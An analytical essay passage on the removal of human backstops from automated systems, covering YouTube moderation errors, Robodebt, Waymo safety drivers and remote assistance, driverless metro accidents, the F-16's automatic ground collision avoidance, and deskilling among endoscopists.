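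Even so, the change in appeals cannot be attributed to the missing reviewers alone. YouTube also set its software to flag a wider range of videos, which catches more harmless ones whoever checks them. People stuck at home may have uploaded different material too. The 50 per cent success rate does not mean that half of all removals were wrong, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3 per cent of them, and people who have broken no rule are presumably more likely to appeal. On the other hand, some people with a good case may not have bothered, since most of these removals carried no strike. YouTube is known to have reinstated about 161,000 videos.

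The company's choice may still have been reasonable. Leaving up a video that endangers a child can do far more harm than taking down a harmless one for a few days, and YouTube did not publish an estimate of how many dangerous videos the cautious option would have left online. But in September the company told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers because the software had removed too much borderline material. The economics blog marketdesigner (2020) reproduces part of that report in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI*.

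### More decisions as well as more errors

The appeal figures in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* let readers separate growth in removals from growth in the error rate. The shares and ratios below follow from the published counts.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 1.9 |
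| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% | 1.05 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 3.9 |

An appeal was about twice as likely to succeed as before, yet the number of wrongful removals that YouTube had to undo almost quadrupled, because it was also removing nearly twice as many videos. The general relation is simple:

wrong decisions = decisions made × share that are wrong

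The formula in the opening section gives accidents per million uses, so it doesn't account for growth in the number of uses. In office work, that growth can have a larger effect than the change in the error rate. Suppose an agency's officers review 20,000 cases a year and get 10 per cent of them wrong. The agency replaces them with software that gets only 5 per cent wrong but handles 20,000 cases a week, or about a million a year. The agency can truthfully say it has halved its error rate, but the number of people it wrongs each year has risen from 2,000 to about 50,000.

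Volume rises because an officer can read only so many files in a day, which had forced the agency to choose the most promising ones. When each extra case costs almost nothing, managers have little reason to leave out weaker cases and older years. Robodebt first targeted about 289,000 possible overpayments for each financial year, some 14 times the number of files that officers had reviewed. The commission noted that those reviewed files had probably already yielded most of the overpayments. The remaining cases were therefore more likely to involve people who owed nothing, so the share of wrong decisions could rise with volume even if the software was no worse at judging individual cases.

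Later safeguards such as appeals can also become overloaded, because an agency that has automated its accusations may not have enough people to hear the objections. In Michigan the backlog of unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). MiDAS can't be the whole explanation, because the backlog had been growing since June 2013, before the system started. YouTube had prepared for more appeals, which is one reason its errors were easier to correct.

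Software that checks more claims will also find more real fraud, but an agency may count its mistakes among the benefits. Even a wrong fraud finding brings in money, at least until somebody challenges it. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. In Australia, officials measured Robodebt's success by the number of reviews completed and the savings made. Throughout 2016 they told their minister that both were unprecedented, and left their own staff's concerns out of the briefings.

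## Robotaxis before and after the safety driver left

Neither Michigan nor Australia is known to have counted the errors its staff were catching before it withdrew the staff. A robotaxi company can count the errors its safety drivers catch, because the car records what its sensors detect and a computer can use the recording to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

During testing, robotaxis usually carry a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software seems about to make a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tested its cars this way around Phoenix, Arizona, before gradually removing the safety drivers. It has published figures from before and after the removal.

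### Replaying the takeovers

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anyone or anything else in part of the Phoenix area, including a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. The list covers 6.1 million miles driven with a safety driver in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

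When a safety driver took over, Waymo ran a counterfactual simulation, a computed replay of what the automation would have done otherwise:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover. It runs the version of the driving software that was in the car, gives it the recorded sensor data, and computes the car's path over the next few seconds.
2. It checks whether this path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user. If not, Waymo counts no contact.
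3. If the paths overlap, the recording may be misleading, because the other person might have reacted differently. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who does not want to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in the replay he seems to run into the slower Waymo.
4. The simulator therefore replaces the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people respond in such situations, including their reaction times and how hard they can brake or swerve.
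5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers led to no contact in the replay. NASA's count of pilots' interventions lacks this step.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the replays added 27 that the safety drivers had prevented, for a total of 47. In two of the real contacts, the safety driver had taken over in time to soften the impact. Waymo counts those two by their more severe simulated outcomes, so it reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. The safety drivers therefore kept 57 per cent of the contacts out of the record, and prevented or softened 62 per cent.

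Cars with safety drivers had 19 of the 20 real contacts, or 3.1 per million miles, and the other happened on a driverless trip. Without the drivers' takeovers, those cars would have had 46 contacts, or 7.5 per million miles. Judging the software by its real contacts alone would have underestimated its contact rate by more than half.

The takeovers also changed which kinds of accident appeared in the record:

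| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the car | 1 | 2 |

In all 14 of the actual rear-end contacts, somebody ran into the back of the Waymo. A safety driver can do little about that while waiting at a red light. The angled collisions were much easier to prevent, and they are also more dangerous. On comparable US city roads, they account for 24 per cent of fatal crashes, compared with 5 per cent for rear-end collisions. Because the safety drivers had prevented nearly all the angled collisions, the actual contacts made it look as if the cars' main problem was being hit from behind.

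In the eight most severe events, an airbag inflated or would have inflated. Three of these events actually happened, including the driverless car's only contact, in which another vehicle hit it from behind as it slowed. Safety drivers were present for the other seven events and prevented or softened five of them (71 per cent). In one of the five, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. The Waymo would have stopped, but the other car would still have hit it at 29 miles per hour. Another road user had made a mistake in all eight events, so a dangerous fault here often means the software could not avoid the consequences of someone else's error.

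These figures depend on Waymo's own models of how people react, which outsiders cannot inspect. Each model gives one response to a situation, although real drivers' responses vary. Waymo acknowledges that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers it counts as harmless might have prevented a crash if the other driver had been distracted. If the 29 simulated contacts came from fewer than 0.1 per cent of takeovers, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, and wrongly counting one in a thousand of them as harmless would roughly double the number of prevented contacts.

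The safety drivers were also unusually good. Waymo chose people with clean driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. It warns that ordinary drivers would probably not do as well.

### Tempe and San Francisco

Uber's test program shows how much that management matters. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on the safety driver to brake, but the driver was looking at her phone.

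The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded in 2019 that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Like Boeing with MCAS, Uber had designed a system that was safe only if a person responded, without making sure that the person would.

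In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The robotaxi, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person in the driver's seat would very likely have realized that she might be under the car. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

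Pulling over after a collision is normally safe, and someone must have planned for the car to do it. But the Cruise car had no person to see that this was the wrong moment. We cannot tell which arrangement is safer overall from one crash with an inattentive safety driver and one without any safety driver, because that comparison requires data from many more miles of driving.

### The driverless record

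By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. On its safety page, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. The 95 per cent works out at about 3 serious crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is very large even at the low end.

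The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot between neighborhoods. The data on its own crashes come from federally required reports, and it counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo is judging its own product here, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can repeat the calculation using the public crash reports. A more serious objection is that the average human driver is a weak standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A robotaxi's real competitor may be a sober taxi driver in a fairly new car. Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with taxis. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's vehicles with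 newer human-driven cars, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92 per cent lower than those of all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent lower than those of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

The comparison also leaves out freeways and cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to show a statistically significant difference. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's comparison would miss most of these incidents because it covers only collisions in which something touched the Waymo car.

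For the objection about hidden operators, however, the average human driver is the wrong comparison. It asks whether Waymo's cars became more dangerous than they had been with a safety driver. Combining the 2019 figures from Schwall and colleagues with Waymo's later ones for Phoenix gives a rough answer:

| Phoenix area | Crashes with an airbag deployed in any vehicle, per million miles |
|---|---|
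| Waymo in 2019, with safety drivers | 0.3 |
| Waymo in 2019, replayed without takeovers | 1.1 |
| Waymo without a driver, through June 2026 | 0.3 |
| Human drivers | 1.3 |

If these rates are comparable, the driverless cars have crashed about as often as the 2019 cars did with safety drivers, and about a quarter as often as the 2019 cars would have without them. Software improvements since then seem to have reduced crashes by roughly as much as the safety drivers did. If Waymo had removed all its safety drivers in 2019, its cars might have been little better than ordinary drivers, even though they had appeared four times as good with safety drivers on board.

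The comparison is crude because the 2019 rates are based on only two real crashes and five simulated ones, and the later figures cover a larger area. With seven events, chance alone could put the rate without takeovers anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.4. But the driverless rate is below that range, which suggests that the improvement is real.

### Why removal did not bring a rise in crashes

Waymo interpreted its accident record alongside an estimate of what its software would have done without the safety driver. It also added each takeover to a library of situations that engineers could use to test and improve later versions. Engineers could have learned from the Therac-20's blown fuses in the same way. A safety driver who prevents a crash may do more good if the takeover is recorded, because the recording can help improve every car in the fleet.

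The company also removed safety drivers gradually. In early 2020 it provided between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, and only 5 to 10 per cent of them had nobody behind the wheel. The cars kept to roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles per hour and did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms. If the replays had been badly wrong, relatively few passengers would have been at risk. Robodebt's managers, by contrast, expanded their scheme despite a warning from its pilot phase.

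A safety driver might still be useful today. Waymo's driverless cars have had about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed. Of these, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, a type that safety drivers rarely prevented in 2019. A good safety driver might have prevented some of the others.

Safety drivers would find it very hard to stay good at the job, though, because the cars go about 3.4 million miles between such crashes. A driver who covered 30,000 miles a year would wait more than a century for one. Given the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described, the catch rate would probably fall below its 2019 level, and safety drivers would sometimes cause crashes by taking over when they should not. Nobody has measured whether they would still prevent more crashes than they caused.

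### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Driverless cars still get help from remote assistance staff, who respond to a vehicle's requests for help from a distance but do not drive it. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. Replying for a company that makes driverless trucks, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that a truck should remain safe even if nobody responds to its request, because it can pull off the road on its own.

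In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines. When the software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it can send a question to an agent, who usually answers within seconds and then takes a question from another car. The software keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the matter before the answer arrives, and can reject the agent's advice.

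McNamara stressed that the agents do not monitor the cars and that their answers are not meant for avoiding collisions. A safety driver could notice that the software had overlooked a pedestrian, but a remote agent sees only the situations that the car sends. Remote assistance therefore catches none of the errors that the software fails to flag as uncertain. Taking out the safety driver removed protection against those errors, while remote staff continued to help with the cases the software did flag.

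*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count would reveal little about its software, since the cars resolve most questions on their own. The argument about raw counts is fair, because nearly all of the takeovers in 2019 were harmless too. But Waymo's 2020 paper dealt with that problem by replaying the takeovers to estimate how many would have ended badly. Waymo could make the same estimate for the cars' questions, assuming nobody had answered them, and publish the result.

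Remote staff can also introduce errors. According to Markey's office, an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had given assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But software requests help because its own assessment is uncertain, so it will often be poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. Whether the school bus incident counts as an operator-caused error depends on what the car would have done without the assistant's answer, and finding that out would again require a replay.

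### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked during smaller outages. During this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but by about 5 p.m. the requests had begun to arrive much faster than usual. Responses took longer, and some cars were left waiting at intersections.

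Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area. Between noon and 11 p.m. they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The figure counts stops, and a single car could stop several times, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 per cent of cases. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

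The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), identifies 42 separate reports of trouble with self-driving cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to record everything. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters heading for the burning substation had to move another, and a third blocked a fire crew elsewhere. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

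If each of the 829 cars had carried a safety driver, each driver could have looked at the intersection and decided whether to go. Instead the cars shared about 70 agents with the rest of the fleet. That was one agent for every 43 cars, which works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose half of the 829 cars had asked a question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds. Even if all 70 agents had answered only these questions, the last car would have waited about three minutes, and it might then have met another dark signal a block later.

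Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could also have made the delays grow out of proportion to the shortage of staff, much as happened with the server leases at AWS. He questions how to classify such cars. On the industry's scale, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help. He says a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

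Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He also thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters, in the article carried by Cyprus Mail, that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for a major failure.

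Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues nearly the opposite in CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. He says that the cars could have pulled over by themselves and that less human involvement would make them safer. CBS reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the cellular network failed, while Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of questions. Both may have contributed.

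Waymo's changes partly follow Riggs's advice. The company can now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer questions from there, and it receives an alert when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. This should help in the next power cut, since the cars handled most of the dark signals correctly. An earthquake would be harder, because hundreds of cars could encounter blocked roads and damaged streets that the software had no advance information about. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

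Many cars can also get stuck at once without a power cut. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes Waymos that ran out of charge in gridlock over the July 2026 holiday and blocked traffic for hours. By August the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reports that they keep meeting situations they were not prepared for. Waymo's crash comparison covers five areas, so it provides little evidence yet about how the cars perform in the newer ones.

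### Tesla's monitors

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car as a monitor. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without a monitor. Tesla's remote staff have more control than Waymo's. Karen Steakley, a Tesla policy director, wrote in the company's reply to Markey that remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position. Waymo has a tool that can nudge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

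Steakley did not say how often the monitors in the cars had intervened, or what would have happened if they had not. Without that information, no one can tell from Tesla's monitored miles how safe its cars are without monitors. Tesla could build a new record from driverless miles, but this would take time. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 2.3 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles. Tesla's cars would have to drive about 1.3 million miles with no monitor and no such crash before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was lower, and much further to show an advantage as large as Waymo's.

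## Driverless trains and aircraft that overrule the pilot

Stopping is usually a safe response to trouble on a metro, but not always on the road, where a stalled robotaxi can block an ambulance. A train that halts between stations strands its passengers, but the signaling keeps other trains away and nobody has to make a difficult decision within seconds. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition that a system can reach without help and in which nobody is in immediate danger. A machine that can reach a safe state after almost any fault has much less need of an operator as a backstop.

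### How a metro runs without a driver

A metro driver protects passengers by obeying signals, keeping to the speed limit, checking the doors and watching the track. A driverless line divides these tasks among several devices. RATP (2016), the Paris transport operator, describes a design in which each train reports its position by radio to a trackside computer. The computer sends back a point the train must not pass, and equipment on board applies the brakes if the train could not otherwise stop in time.

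The Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, uses coils along the track to transmit the permitted speed, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). The train slows or stops if it goes too fast, a door is not properly closed, air pressure falls, or the speed signal disappears. The train therefore stops by default when a transmitter breaks, whereas a driver who misses a warning carries on.

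Gates along the Yokohama platforms open with the train doors, and the train gets permission to leave only when both are closed. Lines without gates need another way to detect people on the track, such as infrared or radar beams. In the control room, two dispatchers watch the trains and stations while a third watches the power supply and other equipment. They can stop one train or all of them. They are still operators, but routine protection against collisions does not depend on their attention.

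### The metro safety record

The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) from UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities, counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, totalling 1,026 km. A later study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger put the total length at 1,686 km for 2023, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. UITP says these lines carry millions of passengers safely and reliably every day.

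That is probably true, but UITP represents the industry, and we can't calculate an accident rate from the length of the track. We would need the number of accidents and the train-kilometers run. We would also have to compare driverless lines with conventional ones of similar age that have platform doors, because the doors prevent falls onto the track whether or not the train has a driver.

Paris Line 1 should allow a cleaner comparison because it ran with drivers before it was automated. RATP's *Metro and RER increasing passenger capacity and safety* says the company fully automated the line, which is more than a century old, in 2012 without a major interruption of traffic. RATP also installed platform doors for the conversion, so even a sharp fall in accidents would not show that removing the drivers had made the line safer. RATP does not seem to have published accident rates from before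 and after the change. Computers had also already taken over much of the driving on the Paris metro. According to RATP, about 90 per cent of the network has a level of automation at which a computer drives between stations with a driver in the cab. Removing the driver from such a train is a smaller change than removing one who drives by hand.

The metro record suggests that driverless trains can be very safe, but it doesn't show how much drivers had contributed to safety. Accident investigations are more useful for judging that, because they show which faults got past the automatic protection.

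### The wrong direction in Yokohama

At about 8.15 p.m. on 1 June 2019, a driverless train set off in the wrong direction from Shin-Sugita station, at the end of the Kanazawa Seaside Line, and hit the buffers about eight seconds later at 25 km/h. The buffers were designed for impacts of up to 10 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The motors took their direction from two cables, one for outbound trips and one for inbound. The outbound cable had been rubbing against a steel edge, probably since the manufacturer built the train in 2013, and it broke on an outbound trip within the hour before the crash. The train kept going because its motor controllers stored the last direction they had received. On the return trip the inbound cable worked normally, and the controllers stored the new direction. At Shin-Sugita the train had to reverse again, but neither cable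 carried a signal. The controllers kept the inbound setting, and when the command to start arrived on another cable, they drove the train toward the buffers.

The trackside computer had checked the train's direction before letting it leave. However, the train reported its direction from a different set of cables, which selected the driving desk at the front end and were still working. The train also had a detector for backward running, which compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction command from the broken cable. Without that command, it could not detect that the train was going backwards.

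Another protection, a signal that stops trains from overrunning the end of the line, nearly took effect. The train received signals through an antenna at its front end, which was farthest from the buffers after the train changed direction. The antenna would have reached the protected stretch after 24.586 meters, but the train hit the buffers after about 24.5 meters. After reaching it, the receiver would have needed another half second to recognize the signal. The collision jolted a door open, which triggered the emergency brake. The dispatchers had received no alarm before the train left.

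The Japan Transport Safety Board says that on a train with a crew, the crew is expected to detect a fault of this kind and make an emergency stop. A rough calculation suggests a driver would have had time to do so. If the train gained speed steadily and could brake as hard as it accelerated, the brakes had to take hold within about 12 meters, or five seconds after it started moving, to prevent the impact. An alert driver could well have noticed from the platform by then that the train was moving the wrong way. Braking a little later would still have made the impact less severe.

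But a different design could have prevented this accident without a driver. On ordinary Japanese trains, the motors generally receive no command to start unless they also have a direction. The driverless trains of six other Japanese operators compared several sources of direction information and stayed still if the sources did not match. The Seaside Line's older trains, which began running without crews in 1994, had no direction memory in their motor controllers, so a broken cable would have left them standing in the station.

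For the new trains, which entered service from 2011, the manufacturer combined a circuit based on the older trains with a motor controller used on ordinary railways. Both had worked well separately and became dangerous only in combination, much like the reused software in the Therac-25. The backward-running detector also followed a design for ordinary trains, where it was meant to catch a train rolling back on a slope. Its maker regarded it as an auxiliary function, while the train's manufacturer thought it was an important protection against collisions. A driver could have made up for that misunderstanding, but the trains on this line had no drivers.

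The train had covered about 522,000 km when it crashed. If the 16 or so trains of the same type had each run about as far, together they had covered around 8 million km. But the cable had apparently never broken just before a train reversed, so that record gave almost no evidence of what would happen if it did. The company has since changed the software so that the motors run only if exactly one direction cable is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves when neither is live.

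### A manual train in Kuala Lumpur

A safe state can also end when people start the system moving again. On 24 May 2021, two trains collided on Kuala Lumpur's driverless Kelana Jaya line. MalaysiaNow's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* (2021) reports the official investigation's findings.

Each train had two units for communicating with the control center. One failed on Train 40 at 6.26 p.m., so its passengers got off at the next station and the train later headed for the depot under automatic control. At 8.13 p.m. the second unit failed, and the control center could no longer operate the train. Staff told a driver to drive it manually to the nearest station, where they could return it to automatic mode, but he went north instead of south. Meanwhile, controllers were holding Train 81, with 213 passengers aboard, at another station to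 keep the track clear. They released it without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back under automatic control, and the trains collided head-on. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Train driver went the wrong way in LRT crash, says minister* (2021), 47 passengers were seriously injured and the rest had minor injuries.

Human operators caused this accident, since Train 40 would have stayed where it was if nobody had driven it. Both the driver and the control center had ignored important procedures. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, said the driver had acted unintentionally and did not have enough information about which section of track he was on, though he should have been reporting to the control center regularly.

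Somebody had to clear a broken-down train from the line, so keeping people out of the cab permanently would not have solved the problem. The ministry's secretary-general, who led the investigation, said that these units seldom fail but that when they do, everyone must understand how to handle a manual train. Staff on an automated line get little practice at this, the difficulty Bainbridge described. The investigators found that the trains had been properly maintained, and The Vibes' *Communication breakdown led to LRT crash, probe concludes* (2021) says they made 23 recommendations to the operator.

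The two accidents suggest different remedies. In Yokohama, a driver might have caught a fault that the automation missed. In Kuala Lumpur, the automation lost control of a train without hurting anyone, and the danger came from the attempt to recover the train.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

In the F-16 fighter, the machine is the backstop for the pilot's failures. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

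The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the software uses the aircraft's position and performance and a digital terrain map to predict a crash into the ground. If it predicts one, it takes control at the last instant, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system but doesn't need to act for it to work.

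The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive toward the ground on purpose. If it pulled up early, it would disrupt their training and give them a reason to switch it off. Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot who works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, praises the same feature in a related system that also prevents mid-air collisions. He says in the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* that last-instant maneuvers leave pilots free to train realistically at close range. Acting late also gives the pilot as much time as possible to recover unaided. It keeps down h, the term in the opening section's formula for the harm a backstop does by intervening when it shouldn't. However, it may leave no time for a second attempt.

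Engineers can measure how well this backstop works by creating the fault it is meant to catch. Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 produced 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights, without a failure. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that rules out a failure rate above about 0.2 per cent under the test conditions. A human operator would be hard to test this way, because someone who faced staged emergencies all day would stay alert for the next one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type. This is slightly less than the tests would suggest, perhaps because real crashes are more varied.

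By April 2022 the US Air Force credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (AGCAS) with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the F-16s, and the F-22 has one seat, so the total is 16 pilots.

Each of these claims rests on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin considers only one of the three F-22 cases a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center accepts all three. The clearest cases involve unconscious pilots. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two who passed out over Nevada. The system took control at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in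 the other. Both pilots regained consciousness in time to help with the recovery, but they would almost certainly have died without the system. The exact number of saves is uncertain, but the benefit would look small only under a very strict definition of a save.

Auto GCAS supports Bainbridge's advice to use a reliable automatic response when a failure unfolds within seconds. It is weaker evidence for flying without a pilot, because the pilot still handles everything except the last moments before a crash.

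### What a safe state requires

The metro and the F-16 can both respond to many different faults with one simple action. The train brakes and the fighter climbs, and doing so unnecessarily usually results in a delay or a spoiled exercise. Boeing's MCAS also took over from the pilot, but it pushed the nose down, so a false activation near the ground could be deadly.

Many other narrow systems have no action this reliably safe. When the autopilot of Air France 447 lost its speed readings, it disconnected and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. A missile warning center can't choose a safe answer in advance either, because ignoring a real attack and believing a false one could both be disastrous. A power grid can shut itself down to protect its equipment, but the shutdown itself endangers patients in a hospital without a generator.

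In office work, an agency can often choose a safe default but may fail to do so. Michigan's software recorded fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. If it had followed the metro's rule of stopping when a signal is lost, the process would have stopped when no reply came, with some delay in catching real fraud.

The automation must also detect when to act, which is easier in a setting that engineers can describe almost completely. Metro tracks keep out most other traffic. In the air, collisions with terrain are easier to prevent than collisions with other aircraft, because terrain doesn't move. The Air Force Research Laboratory successfully flight-tested an automatic system for both kinds of collision in 2017. But ahead of further tests planned for 2022, it said the system still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions. City streets are even less predictable,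 and the attackers of Ukraine's grid deliberately created conditions that its designers had not planned for.

Finally, the protection should not depend on the part whose failure it is meant to catch. On the Yokohama train, the detector for backward running relied on the same cable as the motors. MCAS used one sensor and had no second reading to check it against. The American officers who rejected the false attack warning of 1979 were better placed, because their sensor data reached them without passing through NORAD's display.

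On the F-16, a pilot's blackout does not affect Auto GCAS, the computer system that has to respond to it. But the system depends on GPS, the terrain map and the aircraft's flight controls, so it cannot be relied on if one of these fails. An F-16 without a pilot would have no risk of blackouts, but it would need some other backstop for those failures.

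## Medical screening with fewer or less practised readers

A doctor who works with detection software should provide the independent check that the Yokohama train lacked. She looks at the same image as the software, so she can find what it missed or reject what it marked. But she adds protection only if she can still find disease without the software and will trust her own judgement when it is wrong. Researchers can measure both more easily in medicine than in a cockpit, because they can switch the software off, or show doctors a wrong answer, and count what the doctors miss.

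### A fall in detection in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over five to ten years. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each extra percentage point is associated with a 3 per cent lower risk of cancer after the examination. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The paper cites an analysis of 28 randomized trials in which the software raised the detection rate by 20 per cent while it was running.

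Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who have used AI software perform when it is off. Four Polish centers had installed the software in late 2021 for a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

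Endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If the ratio that Zhang and colleagues give applied here, a lasting fall of six points would be associated with about a fifth more cancers after colonoscopy.

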